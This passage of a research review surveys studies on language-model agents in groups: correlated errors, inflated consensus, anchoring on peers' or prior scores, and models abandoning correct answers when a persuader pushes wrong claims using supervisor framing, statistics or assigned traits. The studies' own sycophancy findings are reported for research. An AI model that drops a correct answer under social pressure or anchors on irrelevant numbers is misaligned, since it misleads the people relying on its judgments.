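With this correlation, adding more models could never provide more than 2.6 effective votes. When all nine models gave the same answer, it was right 90.9% of the time. The models averaged about 68% accuracy individually, so unanimity was still informative. But unanimous answers from independent models of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time, an error rate hundreds of times lower.

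Choosing better models may not stop them from agreeing on wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among more accurate models, and among those with the same developer or architecture. A developer can instead measure how often unanimous answers were wrong in past decisions. The conformal methods covered later are based on this idea.

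### How model groups compare with human groups

People in groups also influence each other, so convergence in model groups isn't remarkable in itself. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) measured how much more model groups converge than human groups do. The study used records of 100 human groups working on the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle about which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. An agent stood in for each participant, starting with the answer that person gave before the discussion. The agents all ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash, in either chat or reasoning mode.

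The result depends on how one counts silent participants. About a fifth of the people never posted a message, and a group does not count as agreeing if a silent member's recorded answer differs from the others'. When everyone is counted, 24% of the human groups ended in full agreement. The fairest comparison uses the 45 human groups in which everyone posted. Of these, 51.1% ended in full agreement, compared with 85.2% of the matching agent groups in chat mode and 95.6% in reasoning mode.

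Agreement was a poor indicator of accuracy. Shao replaced the letters and numbers on the cards with words such as "maple" and "lantern", so that the agents couldn't rely on remembering the well-known answer. In reasoning mode, 98.7% of the groups still agreed, but 74.0% agreed on a wrong answer and only 24.7% on the right one. With the original cards, 84.0% had agreed on the right answer.

In another test, Shao hid the agents' messages from each other. In chat mode, the share of groups in full agreement fell from 87% to 31%, so most of the agreement came from the discussion. In reasoning mode, it fell only from 100% to 91%, even though the agents had started from different people's answers. These agents agreed mainly because they ran on the same model, so removing the discussion would not have made their votes independent.

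The comparison covers one puzzle and mainly one model, although groups of Qwen3-14B agents also agreed far more often than people did (65.7% of cases compared with 24% when everyone is counted). Shao measured final answers, not stated confidence, so we can't tell from the results whether the agents were also too sure of the answers they agreed on.

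## Agents that exchange probabilities

Agents can also exchange probabilities, such as a 65% chance that a claim is true. If a peer has information the model lacks, the peer's probability is evidence, and the model should move its own estimate towards it or even past it. But an estimate can also shift towards a number that carries no information, an effect psychologists call *anchoring*. An experimenter who sees a model move towards a peer's probability has to work out whether the model was responding to evidence or anchoring.

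### Anchoring

In 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations, just after a wheel of fortune had stopped at 10 or 65. People who saw 10 estimated 25%, and people who saw 65 estimated 45%. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) put similar questions to six small open models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2 7B. Valencia-Clavijo calculated each model's expected answer from the probabilities it gave to every percentage from 0 to 100. The higher starting number, or anchor, usually raised the expected answer, but the size of the increase varied widely between models.

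In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) used an even more obviously irrelevant number, the result of a slot machine. They asked Qwen and Llama models with 7 to 8 billion parameters 100 factual questions, each with nine numerical options. The control prompt replaced the slot machine's number with a string of X's. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a high anchor moved the expected answer up by 20% of the range of options, and a low anchor moved it down by 14%. On a question with anchors of 15 and 49 days, 20% of the range is about 7 days. The instruction-tuned Llama model's expected answer moved by only 2% and 6%.

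A model's confidence affects how easily an anchor moves it. According to Owusu and colleagues, an earlier paper by Owusu and Feldman (2026) found that models can resist an anchor when they are confidently wrong, while models with low confidence remain susceptible even when they are accurate. Resistance to an anchor therefore indicates a model's confidence rather than its accuracy.

Anchoring matters in practice when language models grade other models' work and an earlier grade is still in the prompt. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt called the text a revision and gave an attempt number and a prior score drawn at random from 0 to 3.99. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the same texts 0.71 points lower with this information than without it, GPT-4.1 scored them 0.41 points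 lower, and Llama-3.1-8B scored them 0.01 points lower. With a pass mark of 4, Claude's pass rate fell by 22 percentage points.

The prior score may not have caused all of this drop. On one piece of creative writing, the average score GPT-4.1 gave fell from 5.00 to 4.80 when the prompt only called the text a revision, and to 4.36 when the prompt also included the attempt number and prior score. Raising the prior score from 1.0 to 3.9 made almost no difference, although under anchoring a lower prior score should pull the grade down further. On a summary, however, each extra point in the prior score raised GPT-4.1's new score by 0.27, as anchoring predicts. The judges also could not know that the prior score was random, so a careful grader might have treated it as weak evidence.

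Warnings had mixed results. On the same summary, telling GPT-4.1 to disregard the earlier score did not reduce the drop, which was 0.46 points with the warning and 0.43 without it. Asking for step-by-step analysis increased the drop to 0.63. In a separate test, GPT-4.1 checked whether marketing messages complied with a policy. A wrong earlier label lowered its accuracy by 7.8 percentage points, and the same warning removed the loss.

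### Measuring the response to a peer's percentage

*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) measured how eight open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters respond to a peer's probability. The models rated 45 claims, of which 15 were true (for example, that octopuses have three hearts), 15 were popular myths, and 15 had no settled answer.

In each exchange, the prompt asks for the model's confidence that a claim is true, as a two-digit percentage. Dhayalkar supplies the first answer, writing one of seven percentages from 5% to 95% into the conversation as if the model had said it. The next message reports another participant's estimate, such as "My estimate is 65%", and asks for an updated percentage. The peer's estimate takes the same seven values, in four different wordings. This gives 7 × 7 × 4 × 45 = 8,820 exchanges per model. In a further 315 control trials per model, the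 prompt asks the model to reconsider without reporting a peer's estimate. Across eight models, the exchanges and control trials total 73,080.

Dhayalkar reads the model's updated confidence, which the paper calls *credence*, from the probabilities of all the two-digit numbers the model could write next:

credence = Σ (number × probability of writing it) / 99

Dividing by 99, the largest two-digit number, scales the result to between 0 and 1. If a model would write 40 with probability 0.6 and 70 with probability 0.4, its credence is 52/99, or 0.53. This is the expected value of the model's stated confidence, so it differs from the token probability of an answer. It also reflects small shifts that would be lost to rounding if the model wrote a single number.

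The *realized weight* expresses how far the model moved as a share of its distance from the peer:

realized weight = (new credence − old credence) / (peer's credence − old credence)

Suppose the old credence is 0.35 and the peer says 0.65, a distance of 0.30.

| New credence | Realized weight | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.15 / 0.30 = 0.50 | Moved halfway to the peer |
| 0.75 | 0.40 / 0.30 = 1.33 | Went past the peer |
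| 0.30 | −0.05 / 0.30 = −0.17 | Moved away from the peer |

Dhayalkar compares these weights with the statistician Morris DeGroot's classical theory of group opinion, in which each agent moves to a weighted average of its own opinion and those of its neighbours. An average can't lie outside the range of the numbers that go into it, so in the theory the realized weight must be between 0 and 1. If two agents give each other the same weight, their average opinion also stays the same, because one rises by as much as the other falls.

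### Updates that leave the range of both opinions

All eight models broke both rules. The table shows how often a model's new credence fell outside the range between its old credence and the peer's, how often it moved away from the peer's when the two started at least 0.30 apart, and how much an exchange changed the pair's average credence.

| Model | Outside both opinions | Outside, against the model's own drift | Moved away from the peer | Change in average, true claims | Change in average, false claims |
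|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 68.3% | 38.0% | 21.9% | +0.229 | +0.248 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46.9% | 10.2% | 18.6% | +0.100 | +0.096 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 22.3% | 8.5% | 8.1% | +0.003 | −0.070 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.1% | 12.7% | 21.5% | +0.069 | −0.025 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34.0% | 8.0% | 13.2% | +0.102 | −0.015 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38.0% | 4.9% | 24.2% | +0.107 | −0.040 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.4% | 3.7% | 14.3% | +0.187 | −0.088 |
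| Mistral-7B | 35.2% | 8.5% | 4.7% | +0.050 | −0.084 |

The third column excludes updates in the same direction as the drift in the control trials, where models also changed their credence when simply asked to reconsider. The peer may not have influenced these updates. In seven of the eight models, excluding them removes more than 60% of the updates that fall outside the range between the two opinions. Some of the remaining updates may be trivial, because in a seventh of the exchanges the peer repeats the model's own number, so almost any change falls outside that range.

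A model that moves away from the peer may be correcting its scripted starting confidence, rather than showing the active repulsion that Dhayalkar describes. Suppose the script assigns the model 35% confidence in the true claim that octopuses have three hearts, although its own estimate would be higher. A peer then gives 5%, and the model answers 60%. The realized weight is 0.25/−0.30 = −0.83, which looks like strong repulsion, but the model might have answered 60% without a peer. The column for movement away from the peer does not correct for this drift.

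Averaging is also the wrong standard for agents with separate evidence. If two agents start from even odds and each reaches 0.70 on independent evidence, Bayes' rule puts the combined probability at 0.84, above both opinions. A Bayesian agent can also move away from its peer. If an agent at 0.05 hears 0.35, which is below even odds, it has learned of further evidence against the claim and should fall to 0.03. However, if agents start from even odds, this could account for moves away in at most 7% of the pairs of opinions at least 0.30 apart, and six of the eight models moved away far more often than that.

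The last two columns show that departing from the average can be useful. Llama-3.1-8B raised the pair's average on true claims and lowered it on false ones, which moved the pair towards the truth. Averaging would have left the pair's average unchanged. The two smallest Qwen models raised the average by about the same amount on true and false claims, so they were agreeing with claims in general rather than using knowledge about them.

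### How small drifts add up in a group

A change of a few points per exchange may look harmless, but agents that keep talking can repeat it every round. If each round raises the average opinion by a fixed amount b, then after T rounds:

average opinion = starting average + T × b, up to a maximum of 1

With Qwen2.5-1.5B's drift of 0.096 per round on false claims, a group would reach certainty whatever its starting opinions. It would take eight rounds from 0.30 and four from 0.70.

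To see whether this happens, Dhayalkar had 12 real agents, all running on the same model, exchange percentages over a network for eight rounds. In each round, every agent read one neighbour's percentage and updated its own. The four network shapes ranged from a ring to a network linking every pair of agents. Dhayalkar ran 80 groups per model, covering one true claim, one uncertain claim and two myths: that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon and that people use only 10% of their brains.

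On the two myths, groups of Gemma 3 4B agents ended at an average credence of 0.79 and groups of Qwen2.5-7B agents at 0.73. Groups of Llama-3.1-8B agents ended at 0.14, Gemma 2 9B at 0.35, and Mistral-7B at 0.47, which is close to undecided. Final credence on the myths differed by at most 0.11 between network shapes for the same model, but by up to 0.82 between models.

Running 10,000 real agents would have cost too much, so Dhayalkar simulated the paper's larger populations with a *fitted rule* based on the measured exchanges instead of with language models. The rule is a function that takes an agent's credence and its peer's and returns the agent's new credence, interpolating between the measured points. The simulations applied it to 10,000 agents for 30 rounds, in 1,620 runs for each model.

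Simulated populations based on four of the eight models ended up believing the myths. This happened in every type of network for the two smallest Qwen models, in 83% of runs for Qwen2.5-7B, and in 88% of runs for Gemma 3 4B. Populations based on the other four models ended below 0.5. Model size doesn't explain the split, since populations based on Qwen2.5-7B usually ended up believing the myths and those based on the smaller Qwen2.5-3B didn't. Qwen2.5-3B may generally tend towards lower probabilities, because its real groups also ended below 0.5 on the true claim.

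For two of these models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B, the simple formula wrongly predicts that populations would move towards rejecting false claims, because their average drifts on such claims were slightly negative. The average weights 15 myths and all the starting positions equally, whereas the populations discussed only two myths and spent most of their time at a few positions. To predict where a group will settle, a developer would therefore need to measure drift on the claims the group discusses and at the confidence levels it reaches.

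The fitted rule predicted the real agents' next moves better than averaging, which had errors 1.3 to 4.1 times as large, depending on the model. The results from the real groups also agree with the simulations for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 4B and the four models that ended below 0.5. But this check covers only 12 agents and eight rounds, and small errors in the rule can add up over 30 rounds, just as small drifts do.

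In the simulations, connections between agents explained almost none of the differences in the final average, but the wording of the agents' estimates had a large effect. In populations based on Qwen2.5-7B, the average over the four claims ended at 0.76 when agents stated their estimates plainly and at 0.48 when they said they were certain. Stubborn agents had less influence than theories of human opinion predict. When 10% of a population never moved from an estimate of 95%, the final average changed by at most 0.15. Stubborn agents mainly prevented agreement. In populations based on Llama-3.1-8B, they reduced the share of runs that reached agreement from 100% to zero.

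These results may not hold for frontier models, whose token probabilities are often unavailable. The closest evidence comes from *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026), which tracked models' stated confidence over five turns without other agents. Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence fell from about 87% to 78% on open-ended questions, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no significant change on average. A drop as large as Claude's could matter in a long exchange between agents.

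### Teams of forecasters

In forecasting, agents exchange probabilities about future events, and the outcome later shows whether the exchange helped. Early work mostly pooled independent forecasts. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) combined the forecasts of twelve models and compared them with those of a human crowd. It also tested how models respond to a probability from someone else, an early test of this kind, by showing them the human crowd's median forecast.

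In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) had teams of three models forecast 202 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus forecasting tournament, such as whether weekly US jobless claims would exceed 220,000. Each team had either one each of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro or three copies of one of these models. Each member made a forecast, then read the others' forecasts and reasoning and could revise its own. The team's forecast was the median of its members' final forecasts.

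The researchers scored forecasts by *log loss*, −ln(p), where p is the probability the forecast gave to what happened. Lower scores are better. In half the conditions, all three members received the same background information, and in the other half each received a different part.

| Team | Information | Log loss before | Log loss after | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | Same | 0.501 | 0.481 | −0.020 | 0.017 |
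| Different models | Different | 0.475 | 0.453 | −0.022 | 0.18 |
| Copies of one model | Same | 0.525 | 0.545 | +0.020 | 0.14 |
| Copies of one model | Different | 0.517 | 0.525 | +0.008 | 0.72 |

The gain for mixed teams is small. A fall from 0.501 to 0.481 corresponds to raising the typical probability given to the actual outcome from 60.6% to 61.8%. Only one of the four changes is statistically significant, and it wouldn't remain so after a standard correction for four comparisons. The evidence for a difference between mixed teams and copies is somewhat stronger. If we treat the two sets of results as independent, the difference between them is about 2.5 standard errors when the members had the same information, but only 1.1 when they had different information.

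Schneider and Schramm found that the mixed teams' forecasts improved after deliberation, but they found no consistent change in calibration. Pooling information probably didn't cause the improvement, because giving a model more of the background information hadn't significantly improved its independent forecasts.

A later experiment, *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026), also found that discussion helped teams of different models but not teams of copies of one model. Three small models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite) exchanged short chat messages until they agreed on an answer. Before each round of the 2026 football World Cup, they forecast who would win each group or match, without access to news. The teams' combined forecast was more accurate than the average of the models' independent forecasts for 31 of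 the 44 outcomes. The combined forecast was also statistically indistinguishable from prices on Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet real money.

The researchers tested mixed teams and copies of a single model on two other tasks, estimating the number of disks in a jar and judging whether a conference had accepted a paper. Mixed teams improved on the average of their members' first answers in both tasks, but copies of a single model did not improve in either.

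This pattern would arise if different models made different mistakes and discussion cancelled some of them out. It would also arise if the team gave more weight to its best member, since a team of copies has no best member. The World Cup results fit the second explanation too, because Gemini alone forecast more accurately than the teams. A single model also beat the mixed teams on the disks (Gemini) and the conference papers (Claude). A developer who doesn't know in advance which model is best for a task may still do better with a mixed team. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that the evidence for mixed teams doesn't directly measure whether the models' errors differ, so it can't settle which explanation is right.

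### Giving copies different evidence

Copies of one model might still benefit from talking if each has read something different. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, using 375 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket with up to 30 documents each. They gave each of three copies of GPT-5.4 mini the half of the documents most relevant to the question and divided the other half among the copies. With 30 documents, each agent would read 15 shared ones and 5 of its own. Each agent made a forecast, read the others' forecasts and reasons, and forecast again.

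Li and colleagues argue that this makes the agents' errors less alike. They model each agent's error as a mixture of a part from the shared documents, with weight ρ, and a part from its private ones, with weight 1 − ρ. If the private parts are independent and all parts vary equally, the correlation between two agents' errors is:

correlation = ρ² / (ρ² + (1 − ρ)²)

When all documents are shared, ρ is 1 and so is the correlation. When half are shared, the correlation is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5. By the formula for effective votes given earlier, three agents count as 1.5 independent agents when half the documents are shared and as 1 when all are. The real correlation is probably higher, because this calculation includes only errors that come from the documents, and copies of one model may also misread different documents in the same way.

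Exchanging forecasts and reasons improved the group's Brier score from 0.206 to 0.178 and its accuracy from 74.1% to 77.9%. Averaged over three runs, the Brier score improved less, from 0.208 to 0.189. DeepSeek-V3.2's Brier score improved from 0.184 to 0.163 in the same test.

The table shows what happened when the researchers changed one part of the method at a time, starting from the version that scored 0.178.

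| Version | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Half the documents shared, one exchange of forecasts and reasons | 0.178 |
| No exchange | 0.206 |
| All documents shared | 0.193 |
| A second exchange | 0.196 |
| Forecasts exchanged without reasons | 0.211 |

The table doesn't firmly support Li and colleagues' conclusion that giving agents different evidence is the key to useful deliberation. When all agents read everything, the score was 0.193, hardly worse than the three-run average of 0.189 for divided evidence. Scores varied by about 0.009 between runs, so small differences in the table may be due to chance. The case for exchanging reasons is stronger, since agents that exchanged views without reasons did no better than agents that exchanged nothing.

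Forecasts further from 50% were still more often right. The quarter furthest from 50% were on the correct side 94.7% of the time, compared with 62.7% for the quarter closest to it. The variance between the agents' forecasts fell by 73% after the agents read each other's views, and by 90% to 92% when the researchers shared all the documents or divided them at random, so private evidence alone didn't stop the agents from converging.

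Li and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that agents can't gain information about the outcome by exchanging only estimates, because each new estimate is derived from the last. But an agent's new estimate also depends on its peers' numbers, which reflect documents it hasn't read. In the earlier example, two agents who each reach 0.70 on independent evidence can justify 0.84 without exchanging reasons. Members of the mixed teams that estimated the number of disks in a jar also became more accurate after seeing only each other's estimates, although discussion helped more. The GPT-5.4 mini agents may therefore have failed to benefit because of how they use a peer's number, as with the small models that barely responded to an adviser's stated accuracy.

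## Persuasion repeated over several turns

A peer that fails to change a model's answer can try again with a new argument. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) tracked models' answers and stated confidence through up to four such attempts. Stated confidence often fell before a model changed its answer, and asking a model to state its confidence sometimes made it easier to persuade.

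### Four messages against a right answer

The researchers tested GPT-4o-mini and five open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on 1,236 yes-or-no questions about general facts, medical research, and whether a short text contains implicit hate. They kept only questions GPT-4o had answered with a token probability of at least 95%, although the tested models may have been less confident.

The first message states the wrong answer as an opinion, for example that elves in *The Lord of the Rings* are not immortal. The next three messages either repeat the claim or add arguments, written by GPT-4o, that appeal to logic, credibility or emotion. After each message, a separate prompt repeats the original question. This check isn't added to the conversation, so the model can't see it later.

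The variations follow a four-part framework from communication research: source, message, channel and receiver. For the source, the prompt describes the speaker as the model's supervisor or a member of its group. For the message, the arguments become more polite or include statistics. For the receiver, a system prompt gives the model a trait such as low self-esteem. The channel never varies, because every exchange is a text chat.

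*Robustness* is the percentage of initially right answers that survive all four messages:

robustness = 100 × (1 − right answers that switched / right answers at the start)

When the researchers also asked for a confidence score, GPT-4o-mini started 3,488 conversations with a right answer and switched in 1,206 of them. Its robustness, the percentage of these conversations in which it didn't switch, was therefore 65.4. Each conversation's record stops at the first switch, so a model that would have returned to its first answer still counts as persuaded.

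With none of the variations and no request for confidence, average robustness across the three domains ranged from 3.5 for Llama 3.2-3B to 71.7 for GPT-4o-mini. Models gave in to persuasion most often on medical questions. Larger models were not always more robust. Qwen2.5-7B scored 49.3, while Qwen2.5-72B scored 32.5 (40.2 based on the numbers in the paper's appendix).

No variation worked on every model. A low self-esteem prompt lowered GPT-4o-mini's score by 19 points on average, but presenting the speaker as a supervisor made Mistral 7B more robust, raising its score on general facts from 8.9 to 27.4.

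### How confidence changes before a switch

In a second version of the experiment, the model gave a confidence score from 0 to 5 with each answer. Huang and colleagues report that confidence started at about 4.2 and fell each round until the model switched answers. Scores that started at 4 or 5 fell slowly, while those that started between 1 and 3 often fell close to zero by the second round. The researchers conclude that low initial confidence predicts vulnerability to persuasion and that a decline can be an early warning of a switch.

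The results for individual models only partly support this. The last two columns of the table compare answers that models kept after the first message but changed after the second with answers they never changed. In both groups, the models still held their original answers after the first message, so the scores in both columns refer to those answers.

| Model | Switches that came after the first message | Initial confidence, later switched | Initial confidence, never switched | Change after first message, switched on the second | Change after first message, never switched |
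|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 19% | 4.17 | 4.56 | −0.37 | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 58% | 4.24 | 4.63 | −0.25 | +0.09 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 67% | 4.31 | 4.55 | +0.03 | +0.11 |
| Mistral 7B | 53% | 4.71 | 4.91 | −0.27 | −0.36 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 82% | 4.30 | 3.96 | −0.93 | −0.95 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67% | 3.99 | 2.85 | +0.21 | +0.31 |

Four of the six models had lower initial confidence in the answers they later switched than in the answers they kept. Llama 3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B showed the opposite pattern.

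A drop in confidence after the first message was a useful warning of a later switch only for GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-72B. Mistral and Llama 3.2-3B lost about as much confidence in answers they kept as in answers they later changed, and the other two models didn't lose confidence. Even for GPT-4o-mini, the average drop of 0.37 could mean that confidence fell by one point for about a third of the answers and didn't change for the rest. The researchers don't report how well a drop predicts a switch for individual answers.

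Most switches also came too early for a decline to appear before them. Across the six models, 62% of switches came right after the first message, so the model had given only one earlier score, its initial one.

Once the model changes its answer, its confidence score refers to the new answer and may recover. When GPT-4o-mini changed its answer on the second message, its average confidence fell from 4.11 to 3.74 and then rose back up to 4.14. In the conversation about elves, it answered "yes" with a confidence of 5, then "no" with 4, then "no" with 5. The scores alone would show a brief dip but not the change of answer.

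### Why asking for confidence might weaken a model

With the request for a score, average robustness fell in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and domain. Huang and colleagues had expected it to rise, because people who express an attitude repeatedly tend to hold it more firmly. The table shows the change in robustness in points, averaged over the version without variations and the six variations.

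| Model | General facts | Medical research | Implicit hate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −25 | −7 | −24 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | −14 | −14 | −14 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | −18 | +1 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | +20 | +17 | −15 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | +2 | +1 | +17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −3 | −1 | −53 |

Twelve falls out of 18 is weak evidence of a general effect. One of the 12 is Llama 3.3-70B's fall of just 0.1 points on implicit hate, and 18 coin flips would produce at least 12 heads about 12% of the time. But several of the changes are far too large to be noise, so the request clearly affects some models, and the direction of the effect depends on the model and the task.

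The researchers offer three explanations. Stating a confidence score may bring out doubts that would otherwise have no effect. The score may have little connection to the model's internal state, so giving it wouldn't strengthen the answer. Or the extra task of producing a score may interfere with the model's ability to keep its answer.

If the first explanation is right, models should abandon the answers with low scores. This roughly fits four models, but not Qwen2.5-7B, which had the largest loss in the table and kept its lowest-scoring answers. A better test would compare answers to the same question with and without the request, to see whether the harm is concentrated where confidence is low.

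A weak connection between the score and the model's internal state would explain why the request doesn't help, but not why it does harm. The researchers could examine that connection with data they already have, since they read token probabilities at every check but used them only to determine the answer.

Asking a model for its confidence does not appear to affect its accuracy when no one is trying to persuade it. *Darmok* (2026) compared prompts with and without a request for a confidence score on 463 cryptic crossword clues. Removing the request changed accuracy by about 0.3 percentage points for both a Gemini and a Claude model, well within chance. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found no change in accuracy across eight tasks. Any effect would therefore have to occur mainly when the model is under pressure to change its answer.

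GPT-4o-mini's results on general facts are hard to explain if an extra task lowers robustness by a fixed amount. Asking for its confidence lowered robustness by only 1 point without variations and by less than 1 point when the arguments were polite, but by about 40 points or more when the speaker was a supervisor, when the arguments included statistics, or when a system prompt assigned a trait. None of the three explanations predicts this difference. A useful control would ask for some other number, such as the difficulty of the question. If robustness fell just as much, the drop would not be specific to asking about confidence.

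### Whether a longer conversation is enough to move confidence

Each persuasive message also makes the conversation longer, and Huang and colleagues had no neutral conversations of the same length for comparison. The conversations in which a model never switched its answer are a partial control, because the model still read all four messages. GPT-4o-mini's confidence barely changed in those conversations, so length alone doesn't explain why its confidence fell before it switched. Mistral lost confidence whether or not it switched, so length could explain its drop.

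*Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of conversation length directly, using guessing games in which nobody tries to mislead the model. In one game, the model guesses an object or other entity from yes-or-no answers, as in Twenty Questions. In the other, it guesses a city from clues such as its continent and climate. One model wrote the hints while another guessed, and the researchers kept only games in which the final answer was correct and the guesser judged it to be the only possible one. They then showed the transcripts to two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

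At a given turn, the researchers compared the model's confidence before the hint with its confidence after the real hint or a *placebo*. A placebo is a question and answer that adds text but no useful information, such as "Does the city contain buildings? Yes." If confidence depends on information, it should change after the real hint but not after the placebo.

The table shows the average change in percentage points across the four models. Answer consistency is the share of 20 sampled answers that match the model's guess. P(Sufficient) is a score that Zhang and colleagues propose.

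| Confidence measure | Objects, real hint | Objects, placebo | Cities, real hint | Cities, placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | +2.6 | −1.9 | +2.4 | −0.1 |
| Stated confidence after reasoning | +3.4 | −0.7 | +5.7 | −0.2 |
| P(True) | +0.5 | −3.9 | +14.1 | +5.6 |
| Answer consistency | +1.7 | +0.8 | +9.8 | −1.8 |
| P(Sufficient) | +12.5 | −3.9 | +3.6 | −10.7 |

On average, an extra turn without information (a placebo) didn't raise stated confidence, but models differed. In the city game, a real hint raised the larger Llama model's stated confidence by 12.5 points but lowered the smaller Qwen model's by 9.3. Length inflated P(True) more easily than any other measure, and in the largest Qwen model P(True) rose by 14.6 points after a placebo. Answer consistency distinguished real hints from placebos well for cities but hardly at all for objects.

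These measures track confidence in the model's current guess, which may change after a hint. Confidence in the correct answer followed the hints more closely. In the city game, the smaller Llama model's stated confidence trended upward over the conversation for the correct city but not for its current guess.

Conversation length also has little effect on frontier models' stated confidence on factual questions. In *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, neutral requests to elaborate did not change the confidence that Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stated on these questions. But their confidence was already near 100%, and each model answered only five factual questions. Token probabilities may behave differently. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025), agents chose a rating from 1 to 5, and the probability they gave to their chosen rating rose over a debate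 whether or not they changed their rating. The study did not include a neutral exchange of the same length for comparison.

Newer experiments on pushback include such controls. Tran has the user simply ask for the answer again in some conversations, and *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) replays the same conversation with the pushback deleted.

### How P(Sufficient) works

For P(Sufficient), the model is asked whether the information given so far is enough to conclude that the answer must be the proposed one, rather than whether the answer is correct, as in P(True). The model chooses between (A) yes and (B) no, and the score is the probability it gives to (A).

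Suppose a model is given hints that a city is tropical, inland and in Southeast Asia, and it guesses Bogor in Indonesia. The guess may be right, but Chiang Mai also fits the hints, so P(Sufficient) should be low. It should rise only when further hints rule out the other cities.

To measure calibration error, Zhang and colleagues group answers by how much of the conversation has passed, then average the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the groups. P(Sufficient) had a smaller error than stated confidence for all four models, both in the guessing games and on two sets of quiz questions that give clues one at a time. In the city game, the larger Llama model's error was 5 points with P(Sufficient) and 66 with stated confidence. For the other three models, P(Sufficient) was off by 27 to 46 points in the guessing games. P(Sufficient) beat answer consistency in 9 of 16 comparisons,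 and it requires one extra question instead of 20 sampled answers.

P(Sufficient) also separated real hints from placebos more clearly than any other measure, but partly because it fell after placebos. A useless hint doesn't change the evidence, so ideally the score wouldn't change either. Zhang and colleagues count the fall as a strength, but a drop from 14% to 3% in the larger Llama model is an error in the opposite direction from a rise. In the city game, the largest Qwen model's score fell by about as much after real hints (13.0 points) as after placebos (11.8).

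The format of the evidence also affects the score. When the researchers condensed the hints about an object into a short summary, the smaller Qwen model's P(Sufficient) fell from 63% to 13%, although accuracy hardly changed. All the hints in these games were true. The score depends on the information in the conversation, whether or not it is true, so a persuader who invents a decisive fact could raise the score for a wrong answer, though Zhang and colleagues didn't test this.

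### What a falling score can be used for

When the stated confidence of a model such as GPT-4o-mini falls, a system could respond before the answer changes by pausing the exchange, looking for outside evidence, or putting the original question to a fresh copy of the model. Stated confidence doesn't have to track correctness for this to work. Kumaran found that it tracked a model's later decision to answer or abstain more closely than it tracked correctness, although those tests involved no pushback.

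The system needs to collect the confidence score without weakening the model. Huang and colleagues recommend monitoring uncertainty separately from generating answers. A system could do this by asking for the score in a copy of the conversation and leaving the reply out of the original. They kept their own checks out of the conversation, but in their examples GPT-4o-mini also included scores in its replies to the persuader, so a fully separate monitor remains untested.

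Disagreement among models may also warn that a verdict will change, as an alternative to one model's confidence. *Jagged Judges* (2026), from Meta, pressured nine frontier models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, for up to ten turns to change their verdicts on texts. Verdicts were most likely to change on items the nine models had disagreed about beforehand. This disagreement predicted changes better than how consistently a single model repeated its verdict (average correlations of 0.59 and 0.42). The researchers did not measure stated confidence.

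A falling confidence score doesn't show whether a model would be justified in changing its answer. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, every message argued for the wrong answer, so any model that lost confidence and then switched answers made an error. But good evidence would also lower confidence, as the disagreement of two independent peers should in the opening example.

Initial confidence also doesn't distinguish answers a model changes after reconsidering alone from those it changes only after seeing its peers' answers. In the debates that Hao and colleagues ran, GPT-4o's initial stated confidence averaged 96.4% for the first kind and 96.7% for the second.

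Some changes under pressure are corrections, and treating every change as a mistake would block them. In *Jagged Judges*, 56% to 63% of the changes under scripted challenges moved away from the correct label, as did 70% of the changes under challenges from a model that adapted its arguments, and the rest were improvements.

The model's reasoning may be more informative than its confidence score. On arithmetic problems, *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* found that one model reworked the problem after pushback and corrected its answer, while another changed its answer without recalculating. A system that checks the new calculation can tell these cases apart even if confidence fell equally in both.

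## Stated confidence compared with token probabilities

Most of the experiments so far tracked only one measure of confidence, so they can't show whether another measure would have changed in the same way for the same answer. Tran recorded four measures in the same short dialogues: stated confidence, sequence likelihood, P(True) and a probe on hidden states. In the main test, Qwen2.5-7B answered 200 questions from the TriviaQA dataset and got 119 right. A scripted user then replied, and the model answered again. All four measures refer to the model's current answer.

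### What a reply does and what answer it contains

Tran separates what the user does in a reply, such as asking again, agreeing, or saying that the model is wrong, from any answer the reply contains.

| Reply | Right answers lost (of 119) | Wrong answers corrected (of 81) | Change in stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
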